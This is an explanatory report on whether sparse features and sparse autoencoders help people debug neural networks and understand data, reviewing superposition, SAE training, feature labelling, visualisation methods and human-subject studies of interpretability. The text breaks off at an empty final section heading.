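# Do readable sparse features help people debug models and understand data?

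## What sparse features are and what they are meant to help with

Sparse features are a tool for interpreting neural networks, the layered statistical models behind image classifiers and chatbots. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, which it uses to compute its predictions but which people usually can't interpret. Sparse methods build the network, or decompose it after training, so that only a few numbers matter at a time. Researchers hope that people can then inspect each number, name what it represents, and use the names to find out where the model goes wrong or what the data contain. Versions of this idea have been studied since the 1990s, and researchers still disagree about how useful it is in practice.

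### Features, concepts and why single units are hard to read

In this report, a *feature* is one number that a model computes about an input, such as the activation (the output value) of one unit in one layer. A *concept* is a property that a person can name, such as "water in the background". A feature may or may not track a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*, and call a feature "interpretable" only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

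Most networks use *dense representations*, lists of features nearly all of which are non-zero for every input. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 such numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). They are hard to interpret one by one because a single unit is often *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on the context. The same problem occurs in image models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates it in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, where the images that most strongly activate an ordinary unit show a mix of unrelated things.

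The usual explanation is *superposition*. If a model has to keep track of more properties than it has units, some units must represent several properties. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. Red, green and blue can be placed at equal angles around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is then non-zero for every colour, so it doesn't represent any single one. The colours can still be recovered, because red scores 1 along the red direction while green and blue score −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. But if red and green occur together, the red score drops to 0.5, so this arrangement works well only when the properties rarely occur at the same time.

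*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, tested this on small networks with artificial data. In one test, a network had to represent five input properties of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it represented all five, with some interference between them. A polysemantic unit can therefore result from efficient use of limited space rather than a failure in training. In that case, the readable properties are still present, along directions that do not line up with single units.

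### Few weights or few active features

"Sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about the other.

"Sparse" can mean **few weights**. The last step of a classifier, its *decision layer*, is linear, meaning that it scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. In a standard network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each class uses 2,048 features, so the layer has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) produced a *sparse decision layer* by refitting this layer with a penalty (the elastic net) that sets most weights to zero. They found that about 20 features per class were enough, with a small loss in accuracy. The features themselves don't change, so each is as mixed as before, but there are far fewer to inspect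 for any one class.

"Sparse" can also mean that **few features are active**. A *sparse representation* is a list of features of which only a few are non-zero for any one input. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, produces such a list. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on GPT-2 Small, including one with 6,144 features, and let 16, 32 or 64 features be active. At the lowest setting, a person has to read 16 numbers for a given token instead of 768, a 48-fold reduction, even though the full list of features is eight times as long as the original 768.

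Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the readable features may miss a good part of what the model computes. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

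Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. A sparse decision layer can use entirely dense features, and a classifier built on SAE features can put weight on thousands of them. Having few weights helps readers who want a short list of what counts towards a class in general, while having few active features helps those who want a short list of what the model detects in a particular input.

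A short list of features is useful partly because it takes less work to interpret. To interpret a feature, somebody has to look at the inputs that activate it and work out what they share. A person can do this for twenty features in an afternoon but won't get through two thousand. A long list can also mislead. In a dense sum, a thousand small terms can together outweigh the five largest, so someone who reads only the top of the list may misunderstand the whole.

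### Routes to readable components

Sparse coding, the oldest route to sparse features, came out of neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a principle that would produce such cells. They conjectured that any given natural image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set. Their algorithm represented 16-by-16-pixel patches as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. It minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty that rises when activity spreads over many patterns. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values, for example, it is 7 for the weights (3, 4) and 5 for (5, 0), although both vectors have the same length. After training on ten landscape photographs, the great majority of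 the patterns were localised, oriented edges. Principal components analysis, a standard method without the sparsity penalty, gave patterns spread across the whole patch. Nobody had built edges into the algorithm, so the result made sparsity look like a way to find meaningful parts.

Parts-based factorisation reaches the same result with a different constraint. In 1999 Lee and Seung, in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, approximated a table of 2,429 face photographs as the product of two smaller tables, one of components and one of the amount of each component in each face. They allowed no negative entries in either table, so components could not cancel each other out. The method learned pieces of faces, whereas principal components analysis, on the same photographs, learned ghostly whole faces that it adds and subtracts.

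Prototype classifiers build readability into the model. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes, typically tied to patches of real training images. For a new photograph, it computes how closely some region resembles each prototype, and the decision layer adds up the similarities. Each feature is a similarity score paired with a picture, so a person can see, for example, that the network matched a bird's wing to a wing in a training image. The network's measure of resemblance may not agree with a person's.

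A concept-bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a list of concepts that experts draw up. The network first predicts each concept on the list ("hooked beak", "red wing") and then uses only those predictions to predict the class. Because the concepts are named in advance, the features don't need to be interpreted afterwards. But, as Peng and colleagues note, someone has to know the useful concepts beforehand. This is a serious limit for debugging, because the list won't include a fault that nobody anticipated.

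SAEs drop that requirement and work on a model that someone else has already trained. They descend from sparse coding. According to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Makhzani and Frey used them to learn image representations in 2013, Subramanian and colleagues applied them to word vectors in 2018, and several groups later applied them to language model activations. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, also group them with methods that describe each document as a mixture of themes.

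### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the dense activations *x* into features *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard form is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per feature and $W_{dec}$ one column per feature; the *b* terms are learned offsets; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

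$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, and it pushes features towards zero. The alternative, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest features, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

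Suppose a model has four units, and their activations on one photograph are *x* = (3, 1, −1, −3). An SAE with six features has learned the decoder columns below. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the encoder rows equal to the decoder columns and $b_{pre}$ to zero. Suppose also that feature 2 tracks "water in the background" and feature 3 tracks "bird".

| Feature | Decoder column | Column · *x* | L1 form (offset −1, then ReLU) | TopK form (*k* = 2) |
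|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, "water" | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, "bird" | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK, the decoder computes 4 × (½, ½, −½, −½) + 2 × (½, −½, ½, −½) = (3, 1, −1, −3), which reconstructs the input perfectly. The four mixed numbers can now be read as "a lot of water, some bird". The units were unreadable because each one combines both features. In the first unit's value of 3, for example, water contributes 2 and bird contributes 1.

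With the L1 form, the decoder returns (2, 1, −1, −2). The squared error is 2 and the feature values add up to 4, so with λ = 2 the loss is 2 + 8 = 10. The exact values, 4 and 2, would give no error but a loss of 12, so training pushes the features toward values that understate both concepts. Gao and colleagues say they use TopK partly because it avoids this shrinkage and lets them set the number of active features directly. Templeton and colleagues kept the L1 form but multiplied each feature in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output, by making the features smaller and the columns longer.

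A larger λ or a smaller *k* gives a shorter list of active features but loses more of the original information, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE can also score well on both sparsity and reconstruction without having features worth reading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no interesting structure, since it would in effect be a catalogue with one entry per input. Neither loss function measures whether the features help people, so evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere.

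### What would count as help

Advocates promise two benefits, and it is possible to state both in a way that an experiment could refute.

For **debugging**, the claim is that sparse features help a developer find a fault sooner, or find one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Wong and colleagues chose this aim because they considered it more achievable than fully explaining how a network decides. Any test of the claim needs a *baseline*, a simpler method applied to the same task, such as reading through the model's mistakes. If the baseline finds the same faults just as quickly, the features haven't helped.

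For **user understanding**, the claim is that a person can use the features to predict what the model will do or learn something true about the data. Researchers test prediction by *simulation*: the person studies the features and then guesses what the model will do with a new input. A guess is correct if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. Peng and colleagues describe a different check for learning about the data. Suppose a feature leads an analyst to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers. The analyst can then mark which headlines are about protests, without using the feature, and see whether the difference holds. A somewhat unreliable feature can pass this test, because the analyst used it only to find a pattern to check.

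Looking meaningful is not enough for a feature to pass either test, partly because there are so many features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) warns that among thousands of candidates, chance alone will produce many apparent correlations with any outcome. If an SAE had 6,144 features unrelated to the outcome, about 300 would still appear correlated with it at the usual 5% threshold, and some of those correlations would seem plausible.

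A plausible name for a feature can be wrong even when it fits the feature's best examples. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" fits all of those cases and scores well on a common automatic measure, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature to fire on the word "stop" on a road sign. Even an accurate name may not reveal much about how the model behaves. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they caution against reading much into that, since a model can represent lies without telling any. A developer who finds such a feature has a reason to test the model but has not yet found a fault.

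## Reading a single feature from pictures and examples

Reading a feature produces a *label*, a short description of what the feature seems to track. Researchers developed the reading procedure on the ordinary units of image classifiers, and most experiments with people still concern those units. Reading an SAE feature is much the same task, so the older experiments are a fair guide to which aids work. Fewer studies address whether sparse features are easier to read than ordinary units.

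### Collecting examples and marking the relevant part

The usual starting point is the *top activating examples*, the inputs on which the feature takes its highest values. Finding them takes little compute, because one pass of a dataset through the model ranks every input for every feature. But the choice of dataset limits which examples can appear. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, looked for a feature that tracks Brazil in DINOv2, an image model that learns without captions. They found one that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but its top examples in ImageNet were lamps. Someone who saw only the ImageNet examples would probably have labelled the feature "lamp", even though the pictures of Brazil alone would have led to the label "Brazil".

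Top examples also cover very little of a feature's range. Nine images out of 50,000 are the top 0.02%, and the feature may respond to something else at moderate values. Adding examples from lower down, for instance a few from each tenth of the range, can reveal this, but it means more reading, and the weaker examples are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, five short texts that activated the same SAE feature, four from the top tenth of its range and one from the bottom tenth. The model picked out the weak example 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So weak examples often look different from strong ones, and a label based on the strong ones may not fit them.

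A third aid is to mark which part of the input matters. The interface shades each word of a text by the feature's value there, or overlays a heatmap on an image. One common way to compute a heatmap, RISE, runs the model many times with random parts of the image hidden and records how the activation changes. This gives only an estimate. Marking matters most for features that detect something small. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into a grid of patches. Features in the early layers seemed unreadable from whole images but made sense once the reader saw the most active patch. One of them detects L-shaped corners that line up with the grid, but not the same corners split across several patches.

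### Synthesising an image

A *feature visualisation* is a synthetic image computed to activate one feature as strongly as possible. Its appeal is that real photographs contain things that merely occur together. If all the top examples show dogs' faces, the feature might track the face or just the eyes, and a synthetic image could in principle contain only the part that matters. The method, also called activation maximisation, starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the activation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the problem as

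$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathcal{L}_v(x) - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_v(x)$ is the chosen feature's activation on image *x*, $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is a *regulariser* that penalises unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Without the penalty, the result is usually noise. Suppose a unit gives a weight of 0.4 to each of 100 pixels that outline an eye, and alternating weights of +0.01 and −0.01 to 10,000 other pixels. If pixels can move up or down from grey by 0.5, drawing the eye adds 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 to the activation, while drawing a fine checkerboard over the other pixels adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the small weights nearly cancel and the unit works as an eye detector. But the optimiser can draw the checkerboard, which raises the activation more than the eye does.

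Fel and colleagues describe several ways to suppress such patterns:

- Penalise fine detail or blur the image at each step. This also removes real edges.
- Require the image to keep its effect when shifted, rotated or rescaled. Olah and colleagues, whose 2017 method became the standard, used about a dozen such transformations, but their method still gives poor images on deep modern networks.
- Search only among the outputs of an image generator. The pictures look realistic, but nobody can tell how much of the content comes from the generator and how much from the model under study.

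Their own method, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes *r* at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}_v\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\right]$$

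The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with some added noise. There is no λ to tune, and the checkerboard can't dominate the image, because natural photographs have little strength at such fine scales. The drawback is that a feature that responds to unnatural patterns will be hard to show. Every version of the technique involves a choice about what an image should look like, and later work has shown that visualisations can mislead.

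### Writing the label

Language models now write most labels for SAE features, mainly because there are too many features for people to label. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that testing how well people understand all 7,000 or so units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, testing the 34 million features in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained would cost about $120 million.

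The automated procedure has the same steps as the manual one. A program runs a large body of text through the model and saves excerpts on which the feature fires. A language model then reads the excerpts, with the activating words marked, and summarises them in a sentence. For example, it might label "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat" and "60 mg" as "units of measurement". Another model call can score the label by using it to predict where the feature fires. In *simulation* scoring, the model predicts the feature's value on each word, which takes a lot of computation and a strong model. In *detection* scoring, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature, and in *fuzzing*, it predicts whether a highlighted word does.

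Paulo and Belrose object that these scores depend on how many examples the labelling model sees, how the prompt marks them and how long the label may be. A low score may mean that the feature is unreadable or that the label is poor. The procedure also assumes that a sentence can describe whatever a feature tracks. In vision, many automated methods use CLIP to match features against a fixed list of words, so they can't name anything missing from the list. This is partly why *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled 6,600 features by hand.

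Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces two labels for a single feature of a small language model. The human label is "physical/human-body-related verbs", while the automated one describes words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Both sound reasonable, but only the human label covers "sleeping".

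Most labels describe what activates a feature, but a developer may care more about what the feature does to the model's output. The two can differ, since a feature that fires on "she" might make "husband" more likely. Oikarinen (2026) points out in *Beyond Top Activations* that labels describing a feature's effect on the output need different methods of evaluation.

### Testing the pictures on people

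In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first controlled test of whether such pictures help people predict how strongly a unit in a network, in this case GoogLeNet, will activate. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or ordinary photographs, intended as a baseline.

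Photographs, the baseline, helped people more than synthetic images did. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. With no references, they were close to the chance level of 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew the technology. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images, so showing several examples is worth the extra space. People did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked as especially clear than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

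This task might be unfair to synthetic images. The two photographs in a trial came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, so they usually differed in many ways, and participants could choose between them on a rough impression. If visualisations isolate what causes the activation, they should do better when the task requires identifying that cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a greyish square covering a different part. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to lower it as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and two of the researchers also did every trial.

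People with synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch all gave 66% or 67%. The visualisations helped a little, but no more than the simple alternatives. People can do better than chance without knowing anything about the unit, perhaps by assuming that a square over the main object matters more than one over the background. Without the group that saw no reference images, the visualisations would have seemed to account for all 18 points above chance instead of 8.

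Fel and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO. They analysed results from 174 of 191 participants, excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Each participant saw MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant areas made transparent, images from the older method, or no images. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group with no images, and better than the group with the older images. The older images gave no significant benefit. The transparent version roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images, which would take someone from 60% to 75% correct.

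That is a larger benefit than the earlier study found, but the units came from the output layer, so each stood for a named class such as "peacock" or "broccoli" and was probably easier to recognise than a unit in the middle of a network. Participants also saw no photographs, so the study doesn't show whether MACO beats photographs, as it did the older visualisations, which photographs had also beaten. Since photographs are also easier to obtain, there is little reason to use synthetic images alone.

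### Larger models and less extreme images

Larger image models did not have more readable units in a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, even though they have more room to give each property its own unit. The study used the two-photograph task to test 767 units from nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about a million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder.

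More worryingly for anyone who reads features from their top examples, people in that study had learned to recognise the extreme cases and not much else. The researchers repeated the task on two models with the same references but less extreme test images, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Such an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. A different kind of response at the extreme is an unlikely explanation, because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top.

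The researchers also checked whether units that fire on fewer inputs are easier to read, as the case for sparse features would roughly imply, and found no meaningful relation. This doesn't count heavily against SAEs, because a neuron can fire rarely and still mix unrelated things. But it suggests that rare firing alone doesn't make a unit readable.

People can score above chance on the two-photograph task even without the strongly activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced those references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32.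 Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order of the two models. Small differences on this task are therefore weak evidence that one model is easier to interpret than another.

### Sparse features against neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of neurons and SAE features in a language model. They asked people to rate both kinds of unit from Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Raters saw the words that activated the unit most, the words whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and shaded excerpts. They also described the unit in writing.

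Some of the units were chosen at random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on the model's output in one of two tasks. The first task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject when a clause separates them ("The athlete that the managers like *does*"). The second was to predict a person's profession from a short biography, a task Marks and colleagues also used in an experiment on editing a classifier.

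| How the units were chosen | Neurons | SAE features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 | 20.2 |
| Largest effect, verb task | 30.2 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| Largest effect, profession task | 36.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |

The 20.2-point gap between random SAE features and random neurons is a better measure of the benefit of sparsity than the 45.5-point gap, which also includes the effect of selection. Choosing the units that matter most to the task added 28.7 points for SAE features and only 3.4 for neurons, which accounts for the other 25.3 points. On the verb task, selection raised the score for SAE features by 9.5 points and lowered it for neurons by 2.4. Selection seems to help only when there are readable units to choose from.

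The larger gaps may still be relevant to debugging, since a developer will usually look only at the features that matter for a task. But the size of the benefit probably depends on the task. Many of the important features in the profession task detect gendered pronouns and names, which anybody can recognise from a list of words, while the grammatical features in the verb task were harder to recognise.

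Even the 20 points may not be due to sparsity alone, because an SAE also replaces the model's units with new directions, which can help by itself. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components, which are dense, were easier to interpret than neurons. To isolate the effect of sparsity, an experiment has to compare sparse directions with dense ones that are also new. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* partly did this on Pythia-70M. Sparse features scored higher than every baseline tested, but the scores came from automated labelling, not people.

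A more basic weakness of the ratings is that nothing can show them to be wrong. A rater who sees a pattern that isn't there gives a high score, just like one who sees the right pattern, whereas in a prediction task a person with the wrong idea gives wrong answers. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters commonly made this kind of error, describing a feature by topic ("text about politics") and overlooking that it fired on a grammatical form, such as plural nouns. The raters were also machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel, and may have been more used to such displays than most people.

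*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reduced one source of bias by hiding from raters whether they were looking at a neuron or an SAE feature. The researchers and 16 non-experts answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Both groups rated SAE features higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where features tracked things like the gap between two objects. This agrees with the results in language models, but the study only measured whether people judged the features interpretable.

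*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a comparison based on prediction, with 481 participants. It used Lee and Seung's non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. For each of 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten new directions from the layer's activations. They kept the direction that was most often strongest on those images. Participants did a version of the two-photograph task with either the neurons or the new directions. They were consistently more accurate with the new directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

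Since the method tends to give sparse results, this supports the case for sparse features, though it also doesn't show whether sparsity or the change of directions is responsible. It also affects how to read the 2023 result on larger models. ResNet-50 was more readable than the older VGG16, but only when people saw the learned directions, so a test on neurons alone can miss a real difference between models.

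### Predicting SAE features in images and text

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports the largest experiment on SAE features themselves, covering six vision transformers, with 377 participants after quality checks and about 13,400 responses. Each participant saw a MACO image, nine top examples and their heatmaps, which are most of the aids described above. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. This avoids the flaw in the two-photograph task because there was no wrong option on screen to rule out.

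The score depends on *p*, the share of pixels in the new heatmap with lower values than the one clicked, and on $p_\mu$, the same share for the heatmap's average value. A click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

If the average value is 0.6 and the value at the click is 0.9, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click on the average value scores 0.5, the chance level, whether the feature fires on a small spot or half the picture.

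On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for ViT-B, a model trained on labelled images. It was about 80 for the general-purpose models CLIP and DINOv3, and about 71 for two others, DINOv2 and SigLIP. People could therefore locate SAE features well above chance in every model, but the more capable general-purpose models were harder to read than ViT-B, which fits the earlier finding that scale doesn't help.

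The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature's activation was within the image. Models whose features fired on small regions scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91). That makes sense, since a small region shows the reader where to look. But the correlation covers only six models, and the 2023 study found no similar relation among individual neurons.

In a second task, participants described the feature in their own words and said how confident they were. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, which were also the ones they were worst at locating and agreed on least. This is direct evidence that a feature can seem clear to people who have misread it, and another reason to prefer predictions to ratings.

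Paulo and Belrose tested people on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They adapted the word intrusion test, which was first used on topic models. The reader sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. People were right 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it 55% of the time. Accuracy was 78% on examples from the top of the range. Scores varied widely by feature. About a third of the features scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30% and was close to unreadable.

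The only people in this experiment were the two researchers, and they did not try the task on neurons. The experiment shows that many SAE features in a small language model have a pattern that a person can recognise, but not that these features are easier to recognise than neurons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores for individual features correlated strongly with the researchers' scores (a rank correlation of 0.83). Where the scores differed, the researchers usually did better.

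## Checking whether a reading of a feature is true

Someone who labels a feature "water in the background" usually assumes more than the examples show: that the feature fires on weak cases as well as strong ones, that it fires on most pictures with water, and that the model learned to detect water and uses the result. Any of these can be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own check.

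### Examples from the whole range

Experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023 showed that a reading based on a feature's top activating examples may hold only for its strongest activations. To check the reading, a developer can draw examples from every part of the feature's activation range, add inputs that don't activate it, and test whether the label predicts which inputs activate the feature.

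Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used detection scoring to check feature labels. Each label was based on up to 15 of the sequences that activated the feature most strongly. A language model read the label and predicted which of 100 test sequences activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths, and the other half were random sequences that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions.

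It helps to score each part of a feature's activation range separately. If a label is right for 19 of 20 strong activations but only 8 of 20 weak ones, it is good for strong activations, even though its average of 68% suggests a poor label. A developer can keep the label by ignoring the feature below some threshold.

### Cases the feature misses

A label can fit every input that activates a feature even if the feature doesn't fire on most of the inputs the label covers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a feature fires on inputs similar to its activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured it by having a language model write ten new texts similar to 15 activating examples, then counting how many made the feature fire. The prompt included the examples but not the label, because a bad label could make a sensitive feature look insensitive.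 A developer can also generate texts from the label, but if those texts don't activate the feature, either the label or the feature may be at fault.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to study and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of these did well on new, relevant texts. But of the 1,347 that looked clearest, with automatic label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of those texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. The share could differ among the four-fifths of the sample that the researchers filtered out.

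Flaws in the new texts don't explain why some failed to activate a feature. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Low sensitivity can mislead a developer. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions, 200 of them about drug doses, and an SAE has a feature labelled "drug doses".

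| | About doses | Not about doses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Feature silent | 152 | 9,798 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

When the feature fires, the label is right 48 times out of 50, a *precision* of 96%. But the feature fires on only 48 of the 200 dose questions, a *recall* of 24%. Suppose the chatbot gave 40 bad answers, 30 of them to dose questions, and the feature fired on only 4 of the 40, all about doses. A developer who relied on the feature would conclude that dose questions account for a tenth of the bad answers, when they actually account for three-quarters, and would look elsewhere for the main fault.

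The 100-sequence test wouldn't catch this. The label would be right for 48 of the 50 active inputs and about 49 of the 50 silent ones, so it would score 97%. Reading silent inputs at random isn't much better, since only 152 of the 9,950 are about doses, and a random sample of 50 would have a 46% chance of including none. Ten newly written dose questions would expose the problem quickly, because the feature would probably fire on only two or three.

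High sensitivity also needs a control, because a feature that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested features on passages written to fit a different feature's name. SAE features were strongly active on 2–4% of these passages, compared with 36–66% for neurons and random directions.

One known cause of missed cases is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one does. A text about algebra could activate both a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature. But if the decoder column for "algebra" also includes the direction for mathematics, the "algebra" feature can represent both, and training for sparsity encourages this because fewer features are active. The "mathematics" feature then fires on all mathematics except algebra, and its activating examples don't show the exception.

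Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, across seven types of SAE. Absorption may be part of the reason, since wider SAEs have more specific features. But in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced most of the loss in TopK SAEs to the number of active features, *k*, which people often raise when they train wider SAEs. They varied *k* and width separately on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. For rare features, this sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as *k* rose from 32 to 128, but barely changed as width rose from 3,072 to 12,288.

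This happens because with a larger *k*, the scores around the TopK cut-off are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below it. The features nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Increasing *k* over the same range also improved reconstruction, so a developer who chooses an SAE for its reconstruction may get less reliable rare features. Width could still matter in the million-feature SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied, which are far larger and give each feature its own threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features.

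### Visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

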